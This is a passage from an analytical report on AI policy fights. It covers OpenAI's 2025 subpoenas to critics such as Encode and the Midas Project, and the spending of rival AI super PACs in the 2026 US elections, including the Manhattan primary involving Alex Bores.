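|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed an amicus brief | Co-sponsored SB 53; joined two open letters on the restructuring |
| The Midas Project | No brief | Published the OpenAI Files, a website critical of the company; joined an open letter |
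| Ekō, a corporate accountability group | No brief | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | No brief | Joined an open letter on the restructuring |
| San Francisco Foundation, a local grantmaker | None reported | Belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | None reported | Opposed the move to a for-profit company |
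| Future of Life Institute | None reported, though Musk advises it | Organised the 2023 pause letter |

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, pointed out that Encode, the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had all campaigned against the restructuring, but only Encode had filed a brief. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of these groups on one of the open letters. OpenAI defended its subpoena to Encode partly by arguing that the group had chosen to enter the case, but that argument could not explain the demands on the other three.

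### What OpenAI wanted to see

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the company's nine requests to Encode so that people could judge them. *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by Thezvi that is highly critical of the company, reproduces them in full. Six concerned Musk, his associates or bids for OpenAI. They covered any role he had in founding Encode, any money from him, and any coordination over Encode's advocacy or its open letter. Two of the six also covered Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid, which explains the interest in Meta.

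The other three requests went well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates; all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it; and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". In the last request, OpenAI listed contacts with Musk only as one example.

There is a fair argument for the request about funders. Musk could have paid through an intermediary without Encode knowing the source, so a question about Musk alone could have missed his funding. The request about governance is harder to defend because OpenAI already had its own corporate records. Encode's files would mainly have shown what OpenAI's critics were planning and who was talking to them. Neither of OpenAI's claims against Musk had anything to do with SB 53, yet the request about the bill would have required Encode to hand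 over messages with legislators even if they never named Musk.

OpenAI made similar demands of other groups. The Midas Project's subpoena did not mention SB 53, but it covered all the group's funders, all documents about OpenAI's governance and anything about investment in the company. According to Page, OpenAI asked LASST about SB 1047 and AB 501, another California bill.

### Calvin, Johnston and the calendar

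A sheriff's deputy came to the door of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, on a Tuesday evening with subpoenas from OpenAI. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates this to early August and says there were two, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He thought the company could have argued that it was acting in good faith if it had only written to Encode's office to ask about Musk.

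Encode had three full-time employees, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, was still at college. "It's terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you," her colleague Sunny Gandhi said in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoena in September, but Calvin held back his full account until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI.

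Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home in Oklahoma on 19 August, and his organisation also received one. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". In his view, it instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, he added potential investors to the list.

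The dates show what else was happening when the subpoenas arrived.

| Date in 2025 | Lawsuit and subpoenas | SB 53 and the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | OpenAI files its counterclaims | |
| 9 July | | Wiener announces amendments to SB 53 |
| Early August | Calvin receives two subpoenas | SB 53 is before the legislature |
| 12 August | The judge lets the counterclaims proceed | |
| 19 August | Johnston receives his subpoena | |
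| 29 August | A magistrate judge postpones discovery on Musk's bid | |
| 13 September | | The Senate gives SB 53 final approval |
| 29 September | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 10 October | Calvin publishes his account | |
| Later in October | | Two state attorneys general approve the restructuring |

Calvin had to deal with the subpoenas during the last weeks of negotiation over the bill. This does not prove that OpenAI timed them to hurt the bill. The company had filed its counterclaims in April and faced a trial the following spring, so the summer was an ordinary time to collect evidence. The choice of recipients also suggests that OpenAI was more concerned with its restructuring than with SB 53. Johnston noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to allow the restructuring. But the restructuring does not explain why OpenAI asked Encode for everything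 it had on SB 53.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon replied to Calvin on the day Calvin's account appeared. He wrote that Musk was suing OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said that a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

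He called subpoenas a routine step that implied no fault and carried no penalty. He argued that anyone who enters a lawsuit should expect them, and that a group with no relevant documents could simply say so. OpenAI had also wanted for some time to know who was funding Encode's work on the lawsuit and SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, likewise described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest.

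Kwon denied that OpenAI was trying to stop regulation. He wrote that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards. He added that it had signed the EU's AI code of practice, tested its models with government institutes in the United States and Britain, and told its employees that they could support SB 1047. He explained the deputy's involvement by saying that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual delivery company, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that somebody had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

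In a second statement, about Johnston, Kwon said that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised the same question about funding. He also dismissed criticism of the request for "all" documents on SB 53, saying that lawyers start with broad language and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce.

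Some of this holds up. Encode did file a brief, OpenAI had a pending claim that Musk was orchestrating attacks on it, and a deputy delivering legal papers is not sinister. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. OpenAI also had some reason to look for evidence outside Musk's own files. According to OpenAI's lawyers, quoted in Malay Mail (2025), Musk's side said in August that discussions of the bid had been mostly oral. Donations, however, usually leave bank records.

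The claim that the subpoenas were routine is weaker. Filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case, and Page called it highly unusual to subpoena such a group. He noted that Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, wrote that he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Kwon's point about negotiation also fails if Calvin's account is right. Calvin says Encode sent a formal objection and OpenAI never replied, so the company never offered to narrow the request about SB 53.

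The phrase "comments for harmonization" also understates OpenAI's lobbying. The company sent a letter to Newsom's office asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU code. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

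Reporters and legislators can fairly ask whether competitors fund a company's critics, since voters might well judge an argument about OpenAI differently if Musk had paid for it. But companies have no general legal right to find out who funds their critics. OpenAI's right depended on a connection to Musk, and its lawyers had little sign of one beyond the groups' and Musk's shared opposition to the company's restructuring. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to launch Leading the Future, whose nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors.

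### Objections from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas within hours. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Achiam agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but thought the company could fight him over what was already public. He warned OpenAI against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

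Achiam compared the affair to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis of trust. In 2024 a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had exposed exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI quickly backed down in that case, but this time Kwon defended its actions.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas. Richard Ngo, another former employee, thought it "extremely hyperbolic" to call them scorched-earth tactics.

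Lee suggested that the requests were less deliberate, and that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This is a plausible account of how the requests were first drafted, since a litigator's job is to ask for everything that might help. It would also explain the requests that had no obvious purpose in the lawsuit. But the company's leadership endorsed the requests once Kwon had read them, published them and called them reasonable.

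### What the courts did

No judge is known to have ruled on the subpoenas to Encode or the Midas Project. Encode refused to hand anything over, and Kwon said Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the documents and declined to answer other requests. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. OpenAI could have asked a court to enforce the Encode subpoena, but it would then have had to explain why a suit against Musk required Encode's messages about a state bill.

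Calvin noted that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for how it conducted discovery in the case. He described this as a broader complaint, though some of the company's critics took it as a ruling in Encode's favour. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in a separate decision on 29 August, the magistrate judge blocked further discovery on Musk's bid and on any involvement by Meta, saying it had to wait. OpenAI had asked Encode about both subjects only weeks earlier.

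No public evidence shows that Musk paid for Encode's or the Midas Project's work. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. The closest known connection is the Future of Life Institute, which has given money to Encode, according to a report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Musk advises the institute and gave it $10 million in its early years. But Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the institute was worth more than sixty times as much, so a grant from it is poor evidence that the money came from Musk. OpenAI continued to pursue Musk himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kwon asked the two states' attorneys general to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring.

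By then the restructuring was complete. The two attorneys general had approved it in October 2025 with conditions on oversight, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a 26 percent stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk took only two of his 26 claims to trial, having dropped his fraud accusations days earlier. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers had begun preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims.

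Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, so the verdict did not settle any part of the nonprofits' argument. The finding that Musk missed a deadline also did not show that he had organised a campaign of harassment, or that any nonprofit had taken part in one.

### What the subpoenas cost

None of the groups has published its legal bill. Even refusing a subpoena takes a lawyer's time, because someone must read the requests, find out what documents exist, preserve them and draft objections. If that took fifty hours at $800 an hour, it would cost $40,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI but enough to pay for several months of a junior employee's work. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism of OAI". For Encode, the distraction may have been worse than the expense, since Calvin was both its lawyer and one of its main advocates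 for SB 53. He described the episode as the most stressful period of his professional life.

The requests also risked exposing former OpenAI employees who had spoken to both Encode and the Midas Project, presumably expecting privacy. Encode's refusal protected them, but they now knew that the company had asked for their messages, and the next person with something to report might decide not to write it down. SB 53 itself was partly about protecting employees who raise concerns. Nonprofit leaders also feared that the suggestion of secret ties to Musk would undermine their credibility, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

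The OpenAI Foundation selected one of OpenAI's critics, PICO California, to receive $450,000. PICO is a faith-based organising network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Its director said the money came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond those the law places on charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. Johnston wrote that the pressure on him had not worked, though he thought it might have if he had been a little less experienced.

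Johnston told Field that insurers had refused to cover his organisation, the Midas Project, after OpenAI's demands. The evidence for this is his own account, and it concerns one group. Organisations that publish criticism buy liability insurance because a single defamation suit can cost more than they have, even if they win. Underwriters see a subpoena from a company worth $500 billion as a sign that an expensive lawsuit may follow, whether or not the subpoena would have held up in court. A watchdog without insurance has to consider, each time it publishes, whether it could pay for its own defence.

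## The political money raised on the safety side

When Leading the Future announced its $100 million in August 2025, safety advocates had no comparable way to respond, because most of their organisations were charities and could not support candidates. In November two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched a rival network called Public First. By June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic.

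### Why advocates wanted an election fund

A safety bill can be popular with voters and still fail if legislators expect to be punished for sponsoring it. Carson said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that he wanted the network to let candidates discuss AI policy without fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep". He planned to spend $50 million, half of what the industry had promised, and thought public opinion would make up the difference.

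The blogger danieleth gave a fuller version of this argument in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, soon after the launch. The first money spent in a primary has the most effect because it introduces a candidate few voters know, so a smaller fund can get more out of each dollar. Politicians who can expect donors on both sides are free to agree with voters, most of whom want more regulation. Politicians had also long assumed that technology companies might spend against them, so heavy spending on the other side was a bigger surprise.

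The point about diminishing returns holds only if both funds spend on the same races. If nobody defends a candidate, an industry fund's attacks keep their full effect. To make its promise believable, Public First therefore had to defend the first candidate Leading the Future attacked, at almost any price. That candidate was Alex Bores, and his primary accounted for more than half of what the network had spent on elections by October 2026.

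Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, blames Anthropic for starting the contest. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the industry fund Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI bills. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws may well have alarmed investors, though the company endorsed SB 53 only after the fund launched. But Andreessen Horowitz was already fighting SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic was asking Wiener to weaken the bill, and the industry side was the first to build a large election fund for the dispute.

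### Public First's structure and its tests for candidates

Public First copied its rival by setting up a separate super PAC for each party. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, collects money and passes most of it to the other two. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, sits above all three.

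Molly White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Public First*, showed in October 2026 that the network had spent $23.3 million in 14 races. About two-thirds of the money supported Democrats, but nearly all of that supported Bores. In the other races, the network spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and about $2.4 million supporting Democrats. In July 2026 it also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project addressed a weakness in the safety movement, which had few conservative organisations of its own.

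In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the priorities that politicians would have to share to get the group's support:

- transparency rules that show the public how frontier companies manage risk
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

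According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), Public First Action also planned to send a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. The questions covered these subjects as well as children, jobs, whistleblowers and the division of power between the federal government and the states.

In practice the tests were loose. An early ad from Defending Our Values backed Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator who wanted to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, which many opponents of state AI laws also want. Public First Action's first ad praised two of Marsha Blackburn's bills, one of which sought to write Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. Carson does not reject preemption outright. He told CNBC in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that it would be "a natural part of our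 constitutional order" if Congress passed comprehensive rules. The loose tests let the network find allies in both parties, but they make its support a weak sign that a politician would vote for a strict frontier AI law.

### Who gave the money

The table shows the gifts that the public can trace to a donor or employer. It draws on Anthropic's announcements, White's tracker, Axios, and the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) filed by Public First, the lead super PAC.

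| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | 12 February 2026 | $20m |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | 21 July 2026 | $20m |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First super PAC | 4 May 2026 | $1m |
| Peter Lofgren, Anthropic | Public First super PAC | 8 June 2026 | $999,900 |
| Four other Anthropic employees | Public First super PAC | June 2026 | $1.155m |
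| A Google DeepMind employee | Public First super PAC | 10 June 2026 | $250,000 |
| An OpenAI employee | Public First super PAC | 13 June 2026 | $5,000 |
| Donors at the University of California | Public First super PAC | Early 2026 | $500,000 |
| Anthropic and Adobe employees | Defending Our Values PAC | Early 2026 | $1,000 to $100,000 each |

Five of the gifts, totaling $2.4 million, arrived between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before Bores's primary. The super PAC sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that quarter, nearly everything it had taken in.

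These gifts are small compared with the money from unknown sources. On 30 June, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so after subtracting that and the employees' gifts, about $55 million must have come from other donors. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had contributed, but did not say how much. At the launch, danieleth expected early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI to be among the donors.

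### A comparison with Leading the Future

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, according to the network | Over $140m by April 2026 | Over $80m by June 2026 |
| Raised from donors the public can identify | About $76m | About $24m |
| Cash in super PACs, end of June 2026 | $31.5m in the lead super PAC | $2.1m in all three |
| Spent on congressional races by end of June 2026 | Over $24m | $20m |

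The super PACs' cash balances make the safety side look much poorer than it was. In July Axios described safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, which was a fair reading of the super PACs' filings. But Leading the Future keeps its money in a super PAC, where the balance is public, while Public First keeps most of its in the nonprofit. Carson had told Axios in April that the nonprofit held more than $50 million. In the second quarter it sent almost $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, when that committee needed the money.

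By June 2026, the public could identify the source of about 30 percent of Public First's money, compared with more than half of Leading the Future's. Voters who looked up the funders of a Jobs and Democracy ad would mostly have found the name of a nonprofit.

The safety side as a whole probably pulled ahead of the industry in spending on advertising for and against candidates for Congress, by several million dollars. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses figures from Transformer's tracker to put the total for safety and "AI populist" super PACs at $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million for the industry's. The industry figure looks too low, because White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, shows $37.6 million for the Leading the Future network alone. White's figure fits better with the network's $24 million by June and the roughly $10 million that Stan reports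 for the general election.

That lead covers only federal races. Meta's $65 million for state elections had no equivalent on the safety side. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group backed by David Sacks, also planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores in deciding whom to back.

### Other donors and campaigns

Chris Larsen, a billionaire cryptocurrency investor, started a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of the companies behind Fairshake, so crypto money was on both sides of the AI dispute.

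Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers and funded by technology workers, had almost $400,000 at the end of June. It campaigns for AI safety rules, but also for workers' rights and against billionaires' influence on elections. Gage classes it and another super PAC, Tomorrow Together, as populist. The $44.4 million total includes both groups' money, so it overstates what people chiefly worried about catastrophe were willing to spend.

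The Future of Life Institute, a charity, may still advertise about AI itself, and these election totals exclude that spending. Anthropic also spent $1.56 million on ordinary lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1.02 million. These figures come from the watchdog Issue One, as reported by Michigan Public.

### What Anthropic's gifts can pay for

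In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) stated that both of its donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The February announcement had described the gift as support for education and policy but mentioned no such limit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported the gift as election money, as did many later accounts. A spokesman for the group described the restriction to CNBC two weeks before Anthropic did.

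The restriction may still have existed from the start. Anthropic had federal contracts in February, and federal contractors cannot legally give to super PACs or buy election ads, so its lawyers had good reason to insist on one.

Despite the restriction, Anthropic's gifts probably helped Public First afford more election ads, though Anthropic can truthfully say that its money bought none. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for education only, the nonprofit can move the $10 million it had set aside for education to elections, without spending any of the company's money on a campaign. Tax law adds to the effect. Election work cannot be the nonprofit's main activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it is allowed to spend on elections.

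Policy education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action's advertising in Tennessee praised Blackburn's bills while she was running for governor there. Such advertising can count as education about policy while also helping the candidate.

### The objections and the replies

Critics think the gifts confirm Sacks's 2025 allegation that Anthropic was trying to buy rules that would help its business. White told Michigan Public that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic replied in February that good governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models.

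The gifts show that Anthropic is willing to spend heavily to influence regulation, but not why. That makes it more important to examine what the company asks for in future, and its requests have grown. In July Anthropic called for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to "slow or block the deployment" of models that seriously risk catastrophe. Governments could use such a power to block one of Anthropic's own launches. The power also resembles the licences that Jack Clark had opposed in 2023 because they looked like picking winners, and a new competitor might find the process harder than an established company would.

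Campaign Legal Center objects to the money regardless of which policy it supports. It counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", along with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, and argues that a few rich companies and investors are drowning out ordinary voters. Carson in effect answers that his donors are helping the majority be heard. Polls show that most Americans want more regulation, but legislators can seldom learn from them how to write an audit rule or when to preempt the states. On such details, a politician may listen more closely to a large donor.

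The secrecy is harder to defend. Anthropic demanded "real transparency from the companies building the most powerful AI models" in its announcement, yet the group it was funding hides most of its donors. One defence is that a company's safety tests concern everyone, while a private person's political giving may deserve protection. After OpenAI's subpoenas, an OpenAI employee who gives to Public First has an obvious reason to stay anonymous. That defence works well for someone who gives $500, but it is much weaker for a donor who gives millions of dollars to influence who sits in Congress. Build American AI's donors could also use it.

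The safety movement also depends on Anthropic for money. The company's $40 million is at most about 40 percent of what Public First Action has raised, so the network is not simply Anthropic's. But Anthropic staff gave 81 percent of the $3.9 million that the network's lead super PAC received from individuals in the first half of 2026, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the money from unnamed donors also came from people who own Anthropic shares. The staff also have their own reasons for giving. Jan Leike, who gave $400,000, publicly complained when he left OpenAI in 2024 that it was neglecting safety. Still, their ability to give this much probably depends on the value of Anthropic's shares.

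Public First's dependence on Anthropic's money would matter most if safety groups wanted a bill that Anthropic opposed. Something close to this happened in 2024 over SB 1047, before Public First existed. If a similar disagreement arose in Congress, Carson and Stewart would have to decide whether to support politicians who wanted stricter rules than their largest known donor did.

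## What the spending achieved in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, and more than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to a rival who also wanted to regulate AI. In November, most of the Republicans either network had backed in close races also lost.

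### The decision to target Alex Bores

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary effectively wins the seat in Congress. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and nearly a dozen people wanted his seat. Bores had worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, including at the data company Palantir, before he ran for the State Assembly in 2022.

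In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls a phone call on 16 November 2025 telling him that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. The network's leaders announced their choice of target the next day. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) quotes them accusing Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act by then, but Governor Hochul had not signed it. Three weeks after the call, the network put its planned spending against Bores at $10 million or more.

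Bores was a natural first target for Leading the Future, which copied the crypto super PAC Fairshake. He was closely associated with a frontier AI law and not yet well known to voters, and neither party would lose a seat if he was defeated. But the attack also gave Bores something to campaign on, because Manhattan Democrats tend to dislike Trump and some of Leading the Future's donors supported Trump. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that wants tougher rules for technology companies, congratulated Bores the same day. He told WIRED that month that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation.

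### What the ads said

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad in December and $326,000 on a second in January. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), the second ad accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. The primary was largely about who would fight Trump hardest, and federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis.

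Bores had worked at Palantir while it held a contract with ICE. He said he had never worked on that contract, had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract that he did work on, and had left because of the company's dealings with ICE. The ad went further than the public facts, since working at Palantir did not necessarily mean working on its ICE contract. His campaign sent letters to Think Big and the television stations demanding that they stop running the ad.

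Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, refused to back down and demanded that Bores disclose everything he had done at Palantir. He also said the RAISE Act was meant to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the Republican arm, not to Think Big, but both belonged to the same network.

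By June, the ads were partly about each other. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. In its ad, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. One of the two ads supporting him used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC sent to destroy him.

### The money and the result

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, somewhat less than it had promised. Estimates of the spending in his favour range from $13 million to $19 million, mainly because they include different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives $13 million for Public First alone. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies about the same amount. Stan, writing after the November election, puts Public First's spending at about $15 million,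 and late filings may explain the increase. Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the safety-minded super PACs, including the one funded by the crypto investor Chris Larsen.

On 23 June, Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg was a distant third. Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. That $10 million and the money spent against Bores came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent supporting him.

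Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Both sides could claim something from the result. Leading the Future had kept Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, and NOTUS called this one of its first victories in a competitive election. Supporters of AI regulation could point to Lasher's record and to how well Bores had done. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result,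 he said only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Adam Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist who had blamed Anthropic for starting the contest, told Rogelberg that Public First had also failed, because it had wanted to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation.

Calvin's explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Candidates who start at a few percent often rise once voters learn their names, and Bores had $19 million of advertising supporting him. But City & State already described him as one of two front-runners in January, when Think Big had spent less than $450,000 and most of that $19 million had not yet been spent. News coverage of the attack is a likely reason for his early rise. Public First might also have spent less on Bores if Leading the Future had not attacked him. If so, the industry's network helped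 make an outsider a serious contender, then spent millions more to beat him.

### Reconciling the national totals

National totals for AI election spending differ because they cover different groups and periods.

| Amount | What it covers | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| $23.5m | Leading the Future's network | 22 June 2026 |
| Over $50m | All AI super PACs, in 35 elections | 26 June 2026 |
| $50.7m | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | 29 October 2026 |
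| $8.5m | The same two networks, general election only | 30 October 2026 |
| About $10m | Leading the Future, general election only | 5 November 2026 |
| $79m | All AI super PACs, primaries and general election | 5 November 2026 |
| $250m | All AI and crypto super PACs | November 2026 |

The first figure comes from an OpenSecrets count that WYSU (2026) reported, and the $8.5 million comes from The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). By late October, the two networks had spent a combined $59 million or so on the primary and general elections. Most of the remaining $20 million of the $79 million total probably came from smaller groups, and the rest from spending in the last days of the campaign.

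About 42 percent of the $50.7 million went to the fight over Bores. Both networks cut back sharply after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If that share applies to the $59 million, about $3 million went to the contests that would decide control of Congress.

Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared for its jobs. Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. But it could also have been following its original plan, since a fund that wants allies in both parties has little reason to help either one win control of Congress.

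Leading the Future spent more in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, than on any other competitive general election race. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million the day after the vote. White's figure includes Graham's primary runoff, so only part of the money went to the general election. This helps explain why the total for her race exceeds the roughly $3 million that the networks had spent on all contested general election races by late October.

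### Why a win rate misleads

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of 92 percent. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If it had picked sides in those 18 by tossing a coin, it would have won about nine. Roughly half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers.

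A political group can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, without changing any result. White counts 84 wins for Fairshake in 92 races, or 91 percent. If Fairshake had also given a token sum to each of another 68 candidates who were certain to win, its rate would have reached 95 percent. A win rate weighted by dollars spent is harder to inflate this way, because a small ad buy for a safe incumbent has little effect on it compared with the millions spent on a close race.

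Leading the Future also backed safe candidates. According to Gizmodo, it endorsed the sitting Democrats Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, who both won their primaries. Most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats. In Texas, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won his primary (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The seat was open, so the ad may have mattered more there.

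The next table lists the competitive races in which AI groups spent money and which news organisations had called by 4 November. The amounts are White's. Some groups spent only in a primary, but the results shown are from November.

| Race | AI group and its position | Amount | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1m | No |
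| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1m | No |
| Colorado 8th district | You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | $977,000 | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance against Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 | Yes |
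| Colorado 8th district | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | No |
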